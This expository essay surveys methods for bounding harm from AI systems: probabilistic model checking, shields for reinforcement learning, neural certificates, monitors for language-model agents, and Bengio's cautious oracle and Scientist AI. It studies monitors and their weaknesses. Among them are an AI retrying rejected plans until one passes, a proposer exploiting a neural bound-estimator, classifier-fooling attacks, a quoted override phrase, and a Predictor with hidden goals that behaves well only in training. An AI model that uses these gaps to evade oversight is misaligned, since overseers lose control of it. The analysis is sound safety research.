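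The network's answers mostly matched Stan's, but its estimates of two parameters that measure spread were slightly too low. Such errors matter most for rare events. Suppose water levels follow a bell curve and a flood requires a level four standard deviations above average. The chance of a flood is then about 1 in 32,000. If the estimated spread is 10% too small, the estimated chance is about 1 in 230,000.

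These networks also tend to work only for the situation they were trained on. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) notes that a new experimental design usually requires a new network. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a single network that reads a description of the model along with the data, and it gave competitive answers on many models. But its answer is always a bell curve, which poorly describes a posterior with two peaks or a long tail. An optional sampling step can improve accuracy.

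Sampling for longer doesn't always make an answer more accurate. The method in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) uses neural networks for the individual steps of a sampler. Its results closely matched those of standard samplers in three experiments, but the paper acknowledges that errors in the networks can bias the result and that longer runs don't remove these errors.

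*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compares networks that make predictions directly with careful sampling runs. The two agreed very well in one setting, but the comparison gives only a lower bound on the error. The true error could be larger, and a guaranteed limit on harm needs an upper bound.

### Why a limit on harm needs an error bound

A doctor who has to read through a list of 30 diseases to find the top 20 loses only a few minutes. But a guardrail has to check whether a risk is above or below a limit, and it can't do that with an estimate whose error is unknown.

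In the battery example, the limit was 10 in 10,000, and selling half the energy carried a risk of up to 16 in 10,000. If the verifier simulated 1,000 evenings with high demand and approved the sale when no more than one ended in a blackout, it would approve this unsafe sale 52% of the time.

A stricter test, which requires 3,000 simulated evenings without a blackout, would give a plan that is over the limit at most a 5% chance of passing. But the smaller sale, with a risk of 6 in 10,000, would fail this test about five times out of six, so the verifier would need many more runs to tell safe plans from unsafe ones. For a limit of one in a million, even the test that allows no blackouts takes 3 million runs.

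The 5% also applies to only one attempt, but an AI that revises its plan after each rejection gets many. If each unsafe plan has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is better than even.

Sampling gets harder when the verifier has to account for an unusual observation, because few simulated runs will match it. *AIS-BN* (2011, first published in 2000) tested older samplers on a medical network with extremely unlikely evidence. It concluded that their results in very large networks can't be trusted, and proposed a sampler that adapts as it runs. The verifier also can't easily tell how many runs are enough, because the number depends on the probability it is trying to estimate. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that even determining whether that probability is above zero is NP-hard.

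If people know how the harm would happen, they can make sampling much more efficient. The verifier could make the power line fail in every simulated evening, then multiply the share of evenings that end in a blackout by the line's 0.4% chance of failure. About 400 of 1,000 evenings would end in a blackout, and the estimate would typically be within about 0.01 percentage points of the true figure. But if the model also contained another route to a blackout, such as a battery fault while the line was working, none of these simulations would include it, and the estimate would look just as precise.

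Guaranteed intervals like Jaakkola and Jordan's avoid this problem, because the guardrail can compare the upper end of the interval with the limit. But it then has to block every action whose interval is too wide to be informative, however safe the action is. Engineers can instead keep the part of the model that represents how actions lead to harm simple enough for exact inference, though each arrow they leave out to simplify it adds an assumption that the bound depends on.

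## Proving a bound on harm inside a given model

If the part of a model that describes how harm could happen is small enough to compute exactly, a verifier can find the highest risk the model allows. The battery example took one multiplication because it involved one decision on one evening. Most systems act repeatedly, so the verifier has to add up the risk over every sequence of events that could follow.

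### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a machine that is running normally has a 10% chance of becoming degraded at each step. A degraded machine either fails or returns to normal at the next step. The engineers don't know the exact probability that it fails, q, but they are confident that q is between 1% and 5%. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of failure within four steps, starting from normal.

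The verifier could list every possible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. It is quicker to work backwards from the deadline. Let N(k) be the probability that a normal machine fails within k steps, and D(k) the same for a degraded one. Then:

N(k) = 0.9 × N(k − 1) + 0.1 × D(k − 1)

D(k) = q + (1 − q) × N(k − 1)

With no steps left, both are zero. Each row of the table below follows from the row above it.

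| Steps left | Normal, q = 1% | Degraded, q = 1% | Normal, q = 5% | Degraded, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 1% | 0.50% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 1.10% | 0.95% | 5.48% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 1.19% | 1.40% | 5.90% |

Starting from normal, the risk over four steps is between 0.28% and 1.40%, so the model doesn't guarantee the 1% limit. It guarantees the limit for three steps, and would for four if the engineers could show that q is at most 3.5%, which would keep the risk to 0.98% or less. But no limit below 100% holds forever, because a machine that can always degrade again will eventually fail. If q is 5%, the machine is more likely than not to fail within about 150 steps.

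Computer scientists call this kind of calculation probabilistic model checking. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the work, which keeps long deadlines feasible. A large number of states is the bigger problem, because the table needs a column for each one.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Statisticians call a range such as "1% to 5%" an imprecise probability. If the engineers had instead used the midpoint of 3%, or averaged over the range with every value equally likely, the risk would have come out at 0.84% and the machine would have passed. Both calculations assume knowledge the engineers don't have. Nondeterminism, which the battery model used for electricity demand, avoids this by requiring the guarantee to hold for every value in the range.

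The verifier also has to decide whether the unknown value stays the same over time. Suppose harm occurs if a valve is open in the first hour and shut in the second, and its chance of being open in any hour is somewhere between 10% and 90%. If that chance is the same in both hours, the risk is at most 50% × 50% = 25%. If it can change, the risk could be as high as 90% × 90% = 81%. A verifier that works backwards picks the worst value separately at each step, so it gets 81%. That bound is valid in both cases, but it may lead the verifier to reject a plan whose risk is acceptable.

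An AI system's own choices are also unspecified, but for these the verifier can look for the best option as well as the worst. Suppose the controller can run a degraded machine at half speed, which halves its chance of failing. The highest possible risk over four steps is then 0.70%, and the machine passes. Models with such choices are called Markov decision processes. They list the states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. Model checkers can calculate the lowest and highest risk from every state, across all the policies the AI might follow.

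Software now makes this easy for small problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for simulated grid worlds in which a one-line query returns the agent's lowest possible probability of ever stepping in lava. The tool assumes that any opponent chasing the agent moves in the most harmful way possible. It also writes the model automatically, so users don't need to read it. Skipping that step is reasonable for a simulation, where the program already defines how the world works, but for a real machine it would leave out human inspection, which is the reason to write the model down.

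### Shields that block dangerous actions

A shield uses this kind of analysis to restrict what an AI does while it is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a shield for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. In one example, the AI must learn to run a 100-litre hot-water tank on as little energy as possible. Opening a valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

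The shield stops the AI from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of the fastest inflow, with no outflow, would add 6 litres and bring the tank from 93 litres to 99. This calculation uses no probabilities, because the tank has to stay safe for every flow in the stated ranges. It also leaves out the heater's energy use, which is what the AI has to learn.

The shield can either give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the AI chooses it. It works even if the AI is opaque, and it blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation. But, as with the battery, the guarantee holds only if the real system behaves in ways the model allows.

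A shield that tolerated no risk would never let the worn machine start. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore allow some risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Their shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it is riskier by more than a set factor. They tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

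One of the mazes has about 10⁵⁰ possible states, mostly because each dot may or may not have been eaten. Dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out, which reduced the number to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and split the problem into many pieces of about a million states each. The largest maze still took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about six hours.

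In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the AI won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won, with or without the shield. Ten steps' warning was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

Jansen and colleagues' shield also doesn't limit the total risk. It judges each action assuming the AI will act as safely as possible from then on, so actions that each pass can still add up to a high risk. A guardrail that checks one action at a time has the same weakness. If it allows any action with up to a 0.1% risk of disaster, an AI could take a thousand actions with a 0.1% risk each, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63% if the risks were independent.

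Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without sometimes blocking an AI that was already within it. Here is their argument with different numbers. Each day is equally likely to be windy or calm, a certain action carries a 10% risk on either kind of day, and the limit is 5%. An AI that takes the action only on windy days, or only on calm days, has a total risk of 5%, which is acceptable. An AI that takes it on both has a total risk of 10%. On a windy day, the shield can detect that the AI has chosen the action, but not what it would have done on a calm day. To keep the total within the limit, the shield has to forbid the action on one kind of day, which blocks one of the acceptable AIs.

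Heck and colleagues build a list of permitted risks from the AI's past behaviour. Before adding an entry, their program checks that the total risk would stay within the limit even if the AI took every permitted risk. In a test on managing a device's power, an AI that ignored safety reached a bad state 47.9% of the time. With a limit of 1%, a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield left the AI's behaviour unchanged. Heck and colleagues' shield cut the risk to 1.0% and still allowed 79% of the AI's choices.

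In a drone-delivery test with a limit of 20%, the new shield allowed 54% of choices, compared with 21% for a shield that allows no risk. The new shield can answer hundreds of queries a second. However, the models in these tests had between 15 and 87,000 states, and a model with 17 yes-or-no variables can have more states than the largest of them.

### Certificates for neural controllers

Model checkers need a list of states, but an aircraft's speed and angle can take any value in a range. For systems like this, engineers can use a supermartingale certificate, which assigns a number to every state. The number must never be negative, must be at most 1 at the start and at least β in any unsafe state, and must not rise on average as the system runs. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair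 or losing games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

Suppose the machine is now working on a job. In each step of normal running, it has a 50% chance of finishing and switching off, a 40% chance of carrying on as normal, and a 10% chance of becoming degraded. Assign 0 to "finished", 1 to "normal", 6 to "degraded" and 101 to "failed". From normal, the average value after one step is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1. From degraded, with q at its highest, it is 0.05 × 101 + 0.95 × 1 = 6. The average doesn't rise in either case, so the machine's chance of failing before it finishes is at most 1/101, or just under 1%, however long the job takes. Finding the values 6 and 101 takes some algebra, but these two calculations are enough to check them.

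The certificate for a continuous system has to be a formula, which can be a neural network. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, divide the space of possible states into small cells and calculate bounds on the network's output across each one. They train the network until the conditions hold throughout every cell, including between test points. To measure how the required computation grows with the number of dimensions, they certified a 95% chance of success for versions of a simple random process that differed in dimension.

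| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three dimensions. Kong and colleagues also trained neural controllers together with their certificates. Their most realistic example was a simplified three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors to fly forwards. After 23 hours of computing, they had a controller certified to make this transition safely with at least 95% probability. It succeeded in every simulation, so the true probability in the model may be much higher. But a guarantee that allows a 5% failure rate is too weak for a passenger aircraft.

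The ten-dimensional check took about 94 seconds and tested a million random states instead of dividing up the space. It showed with very high confidence that the conditions hold for all but about 0.013% of states, weighted by how likely the sampling was to draw them. If the conditions fail in the remainder, the bound may be wrong. This makes the guarantee weaker, especially for an AI under pressure to find states where the conditions fail.

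*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find certificates without a separate search. Many reinforcement-learning systems already estimate how much future reward to expect from each state. With suitably chosen rewards, and under some technical conditions, these estimates can be turned into a certificate for a policy that meets its specification. Someone still has to check the result. The paper tests the method only on a small grid world, and it covers only specifications that the policy meets with probability one. A limit such as "at most 1%" would require extending the method.

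### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can read files, run commands and send emails, and nobody can list all the possible states of its environment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) models only the part that matters for one kind of harm, such as leaking sensitive information. Before each action, a monitor calculates the highest possible probability that the action would break the rules.

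In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 90% chance of being sensitive and B a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive information from A survives redaction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 27.2%.

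But these events may not be independent. If the tool fails only on sensitive files, the chance that something remains from A is 10%. If, in addition, B is sensitive only when nothing remains from A, the two risks add up to 30%, the highest value that any pattern of correlations allows. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block this email if it used that upper bound, but would send it if it assumed independence.

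The difference can be much bigger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming the runs are independent gives only a 1% chance that both fail. If the tool misses the same name each time, the true chance is 10%.

Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for all but small examples, because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that tracks only individual facts and pairs of facts. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it. On 197 sequences of computer commands, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every action over the limit and no others, and took 0.22 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the actions it should have blocked.

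However, the researchers generated the probabilities for this test at random and used the exact worst case to decide which actions should have been blocked. The test therefore shows that the fast method agrees with the exact calculation, not that it would stop real leaks. They also left out the more complicated tasks, for which the exact calculation was infeasible.

Allowing for every possible correlation makes the bound looser as tasks get longer. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% under independence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that on long tasks the bound can approach 100% even if every individual risk is tiny, and the monitor would then block everything. People also have to describe by hand what each tool does, which is impractical for agents that write and run their own programs. Finally,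 the method assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, so an attacker who can write text that the classifier mislabels would invalidate the bound.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single check can never be enough. They describe a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules, for example by rejecting a visit during rest hours. The second checks the plan against current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls the robot's movements while it carries out the plan. Each layer relies on the one before it and has its own probability of working. If each works 99% of the time, all three work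 at least 97% of the time, however their failures are correlated.

The design has three layers because the necessary information arrives at different times. No one can know that a room is closed when the instructions are first given. This is a good reason to check more than once, but one verifier could run all the checks using a single world model. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that this just recreates the three layers inside one component. Their proposal is a sketch, and they list estimating the layers' probabilities from real use as an open problem. Even a 97% guarantee for each plan would allow up to three failures per hundred plans on average.

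### An argument that verification must be incomplete

The limits so far come from limited computing power or missing information. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims another limit that no amount of computing can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour's complexity is high enough.

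The proof is by contradiction. If a verifier could prove statements of the form "this behaviour follows the rules and its complexity is greater than n", for any n, then a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of these and print the behaviour. But that program would itself be a short description of the behaviour, so the complexity couldn't be greater than n.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It shows that a verifier can't prove both that a behaviour follows the rules and that it is highly complex. The difficulty lies in proving the complexity, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 to be impossible beyond some point. A safety verifier needs to prove only that the behaviour follows the rules. If the rule is that a message must be under a million characters long, a program can check any message by counting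 its characters, however random they are.

Given enough time, a computer can always work out the risk over a fixed number of steps in a finite model with stated probabilities. This guarantee doesn't extend to programs in general, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A verifier can handle that limit by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

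Hasan recommends that each decision come with its own proof, which certificates provide. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't fit the conclusion, because if some safe behaviour had no proof, nobody could attach one to it.

### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs that once took experts years now take AI systems days or weeks. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

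This removes one of the main practical objections to demanding proofs of safety. AI systems may also find general arguments that replace checking hundreds of thousands of cells, which would help with systems of more than five dimensions. If proofs are quick to produce, engineers can correct a number in the model and get a new proof the same day, instead of losing months of work.

A proof checker takes the model and the specification as given, so a proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong statement. This is a concern for proofs about harm because people still disagree about what counts as harm, whereas mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says.

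A better prover can't prove a bound that the model doesn't support. No AI can prove that the machine meets its 1% limit over four steps, because the risk is 1.40% at the top of the engineers' range for q. The engineers would have to narrow that range by observing degraded machines. To show with 95% confidence that q is at most 3.5%, they would need to see 85 degraded machines in a row return to normal without a failure.

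## Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

The degrading machine example used one model with an uncertain number in it. Often, several rival models fit the records but predict different results for the same action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a guardrail for this situation. It keeps every model, or "theory", and judges each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

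They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can approve a disastrous action if the correct member is outvoted. The committee could instead act on the highest estimate of harm from any member, which can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. But then one member with a far-fetched fear could block every action, so the committee needs a rule for excluding theories that the evidence has made too improbable.

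### Three theories of one reactor

Suppose an AI running a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor more than usual, and three theories of the reaction fit the records so far.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of an accident | Posterior as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reaction stays stable | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.90 / 0.90 = 100% |
| B: an impurity speeds it up | 0.08 | 5% | 0.08 / 0.98 = 8.2% |
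| C: it runs away | 0.02 | 60% | 0.02 / 1.00 = 2% |

The average risk is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 1.7%. If the plant's limit is 2%, a guardrail that uses this average would approve the action, even though the risk is 60% if theory C is true.

The cautious guardrail uses the last column. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, then divides each theory's posterior by the total for that theory and every more probable one. It drops any theory for which this ratio is below a chosen number, α. The bound is the highest risk among the theories that remain. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops theory C, so the bound is 5%. With α = 0.009, it keeps all three, and the bound is 60%.

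The plant would reject the action in both cases, but with a limit of 10% the choice of α would decide the matter.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Let h(τ) be the probability, according to theory τ, that the proposed action causes harm, and let τ* be the true theory. Both theorems assume that τ* is on the list and has a prior probability above zero, which may not be true.

The first, Proposition 3.3, is for observations that are independent samples from a fixed source, such as repeated tests under the same conditions. It states that after enough observations,

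h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), where τ̃ is the theory with the highest value of P(τ | data) × h(τ)

With enough data of this kind, the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, a theory less pessimistic than the true theory can't have a higher product than it, so τ̃ must be at least as pessimistic as the true theory. In the reactor example, the products are 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.012, so τ̃ is theory C and the bound is 60%.

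The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and with too few the rule can fail. If a fourth theory had a posterior of 1% and a risk of 90%, the product of the two would be 0.009, and the rule would still choose theory C. The bound would then be 60%, even if the fourth theory were true and the actual risk were 90%.

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independent samples. This matters because an AI's actions affect what it observes next. Choose δ, the chance of failure that people will accept. If α < δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

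h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) among the theories that the guardrail keeps

at every step and for every action. Suppose the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the plant wants 90% confidence. Then δ is 0.1 and α has to be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A value of 0.05 is too high, so the plant has to use the 60% bound.

The proof uses the same idea as the example of the gambler who plays only fair games. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average as data come in. If the theory's prior is 0.1, the reciprocal starts at 10, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. So with at least 90% probability, the posterior stays above 0.01 and a guardrail with α = 0.009 never drops the theory.

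The 10% chance of failure covers the whole run, so an AI can't improve its odds by proposing one action after another, as it could with the simulation test, where each unsafe plan had a 5% chance of passing. But the guardrail, like Jansen and colleagues' shield, judges each action separately and doesn't limit their total risk.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. A common kind of prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory that takes 40 bits, or about five characters of text, then has a prior of about one in a trillion, and α has to be below roughly one in ten trillion. Any theory with a share above that level can block an action.

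Evidence can eliminate most bad theories even at this level. If a false theory starts out as probable as the truth, and each observation is twice as probable under the truth, 44 observations are enough to eliminate it. The troublesome theories agree with the truth about everything in the records and disagree only about the proposed action. For example, the theory that a reactor behaves normally up to 200 degrees and explodes above that perfectly fits years of records from below 200 degrees.

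In the example, one harmless run at the higher temperature would cut theory C's posterior to 0.8%, and with α = 0.009 the bound would drop to 5%. But the guardrail blocks that run, so the evidence has to come from a safer source, such as a laboratory test on a few grams. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

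### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a machine with ten levers, a standard problem called a bandit. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the best lever's average payout. The most profitable levers are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to resemble a business where profit conflicts with safety.

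An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all the theories have the same prior. The agent sees every payout and updates its probabilities. The guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated risk of explosion is over a limit, and the episode ends if the guardrail forbids every lever.

The results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail kept very few theories and rarely rejected a lever, so the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averages over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as one with a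 low α.

For comparison, the researchers included a guardrail that used the true theory. It almost eliminated deaths when the limit was low enough, but with a limit of 10% the agent often died. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying.

The theorem looks hard to use in practice. With a prior of 1 in 1,024, 90% confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001, where the guardrail rejects almost everything. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe levers. For levers with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

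The simulation was also small enough to compute every theory's posterior. A realistic model would need approximate inference, and Bengio and colleagues expect finding the set of plausible theories to be much harder than approximating the posterior. A neural network that estimates the bound will make mistakes, and the AI that proposes actions could learn to exploit them.

### Scientist AI

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. It would first be used to monitor AI agents such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

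Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal argument for the safety of Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think that today's AI systems pick up unintended goals from imitating human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and from later training that rewards answers people like. Scientist AI would change both the data and the training.

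#### Labelling claims as claims

Before training, software would label every record as either a fact or a communication. Facts would be direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results. Everything else would be recorded as a communication, along with who made it, where and when. For example, the data would include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but would not include the claim itself as a fact.

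The system then has to explain why people say what they say. Training would make it consider, as one possible explanation for each claim, that the claim is true. If a hundred papers report that a compound is poisonous, the simplest explanation is often that the compound is poisonous. If a chatbot's transcript contains "please don't switch me off", the system has to explain the sentence and gets no reward for producing more like it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the system treats an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words.

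This is a sensible way to use unreliable text, but Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must achieve without providing an algorithm. They also say the system should not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train it from scratch.

#### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

Someone who wants to predict football results accurately has an incentive to fix matches. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. An AI could similarly make its predictions come true if training rewarded it for being right about events that its answers had affected.

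Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of past data. Developers couldn't reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, or choose between versions by how well they performed in use. They could add later observations to the data for a future version. The system could still predict the effects of its own answers, because the model treats giving an answer as an intervention. But training wouldn't favour one effect over another.

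Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically and call it consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely according to the prior, swapping them must not change how training treats the system. They illustrate it with a point that moves left or right at each step. The published forecast partly determines which way the point goes, so publishing any of many different forecasts would make it come true. To steer the point to +5, a system could forecast "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. A system that satisfies the condition can't do this, because any pull towards +5 would have to come with an equal pull towards −5. But it can still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the world has.

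They concede that the mathematical requirement is hard to test from the outside. The informal requirement may also be hard to stick to. If users complained about one version and engineers responded by trying a different training method, the engineers would be selecting on consequences, even if no single training run did.

#### Predictor, Explainer and guardrail

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. It can do this directly or by using the Explainer, another learned component, which suggests other relevant statements.

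Suppose someone asks whether the town's power line will fail tonight. The Explainer might suggest considering whether the wind will reach gale force. If the Predictor gives a gale a 20% chance, and gives the line a 1.6% chance of failing in a gale and a 0.1% chance otherwise, the answer is

0.2 × 1.6% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.4%

In practice, the system would average over several sets of suggested statements. Training penalises the Predictor when its direct answers and its reasoning disagree.

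The guardrail uses the same Predictor that produces the answers. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary software queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If the difference is too large, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

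The comparison assumes that saying nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that when saying nothing is also risky, the threshold needs separate analysis.

This guardrail is also less pessimistic than the one from 2024. The Predictor's probability is an average over theories, so in the reactor example it would be 1.7% rather than 60%. Bengio and colleagues rely on cautious thresholds and safety margins instead. Averaging makes the system more useful, and in the bandit experiment it did about as well as the pessimistic rule with intermediate values of α. But Proposition 4.5 doesn't cover averaging, because the true risk can easily be higher than the average.

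### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if training rewards only accuracy, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting one:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both numbers are defined by grouping all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion,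 the upper bound is 100%, so the theorem doesn't limit the chance.

The proof is short given these two numbers. In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell and training can multiply it by at most C_bad, so adding up the bands gives the result. The safety argument therefore depends on whether the two numbers are small, and nobody knows how to calculate either.

#### Is R_shell small?

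Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot would have to mislead 100 users over 100 critical turns each to cause such harm. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But mistakes in a neural network are rarely independent. A Predictor that had failed to learn that gradual persuasion can damage people might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors in a band had that gap, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training score. This seems the weakest point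 in the argument, because a single misconception can cause a lot of harm.

#### Is C_bad small?

The argument for a small C_bad is that training does not depend on the consequences of answers, so nothing directs it towards the dangerous Predictors. One objection is that selecting for accuracy could produce a network with goals of its own, which predicts well in order to be deployed. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to make a coordinated set of wrong predictions to cause harm, which the training score penalises.

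That reply works if the network's mistakes show up in training. A network that answered honestly in training and made mistakes only on rare questions after deployment might be penalized very little. Training would have to cover the safety questions well enough to catch this, and Bengio and colleagues do require it to give those questions some minimum weight.

They propose two ways to look for evidence against their argument. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, or check whether anything the training algorithm can detect also predicts danger. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though failing to find any wouldn't establish it.

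#### What is proved and what is argued

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior meets the mathematical version of consequence-invariance | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argued |
| Statements about facts will come to mean what people intend | Argued |
| With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior on the questions it meets in use | Assumed |
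| The ideal posterior, behind the guardrail, keeps the total risk within the limit | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

People who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result instead. If the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then the Predictor becomes safe too. But this holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, and it depends on the last two rows of the table.

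The theorem also measures harm by the ideal posterior, not by what really happens. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor may miss it, and the hazard won't count as dangerous under the theorem.

### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and data chosen to produce a harmful posterior. They also exclude questions designed to fool the system, agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors.

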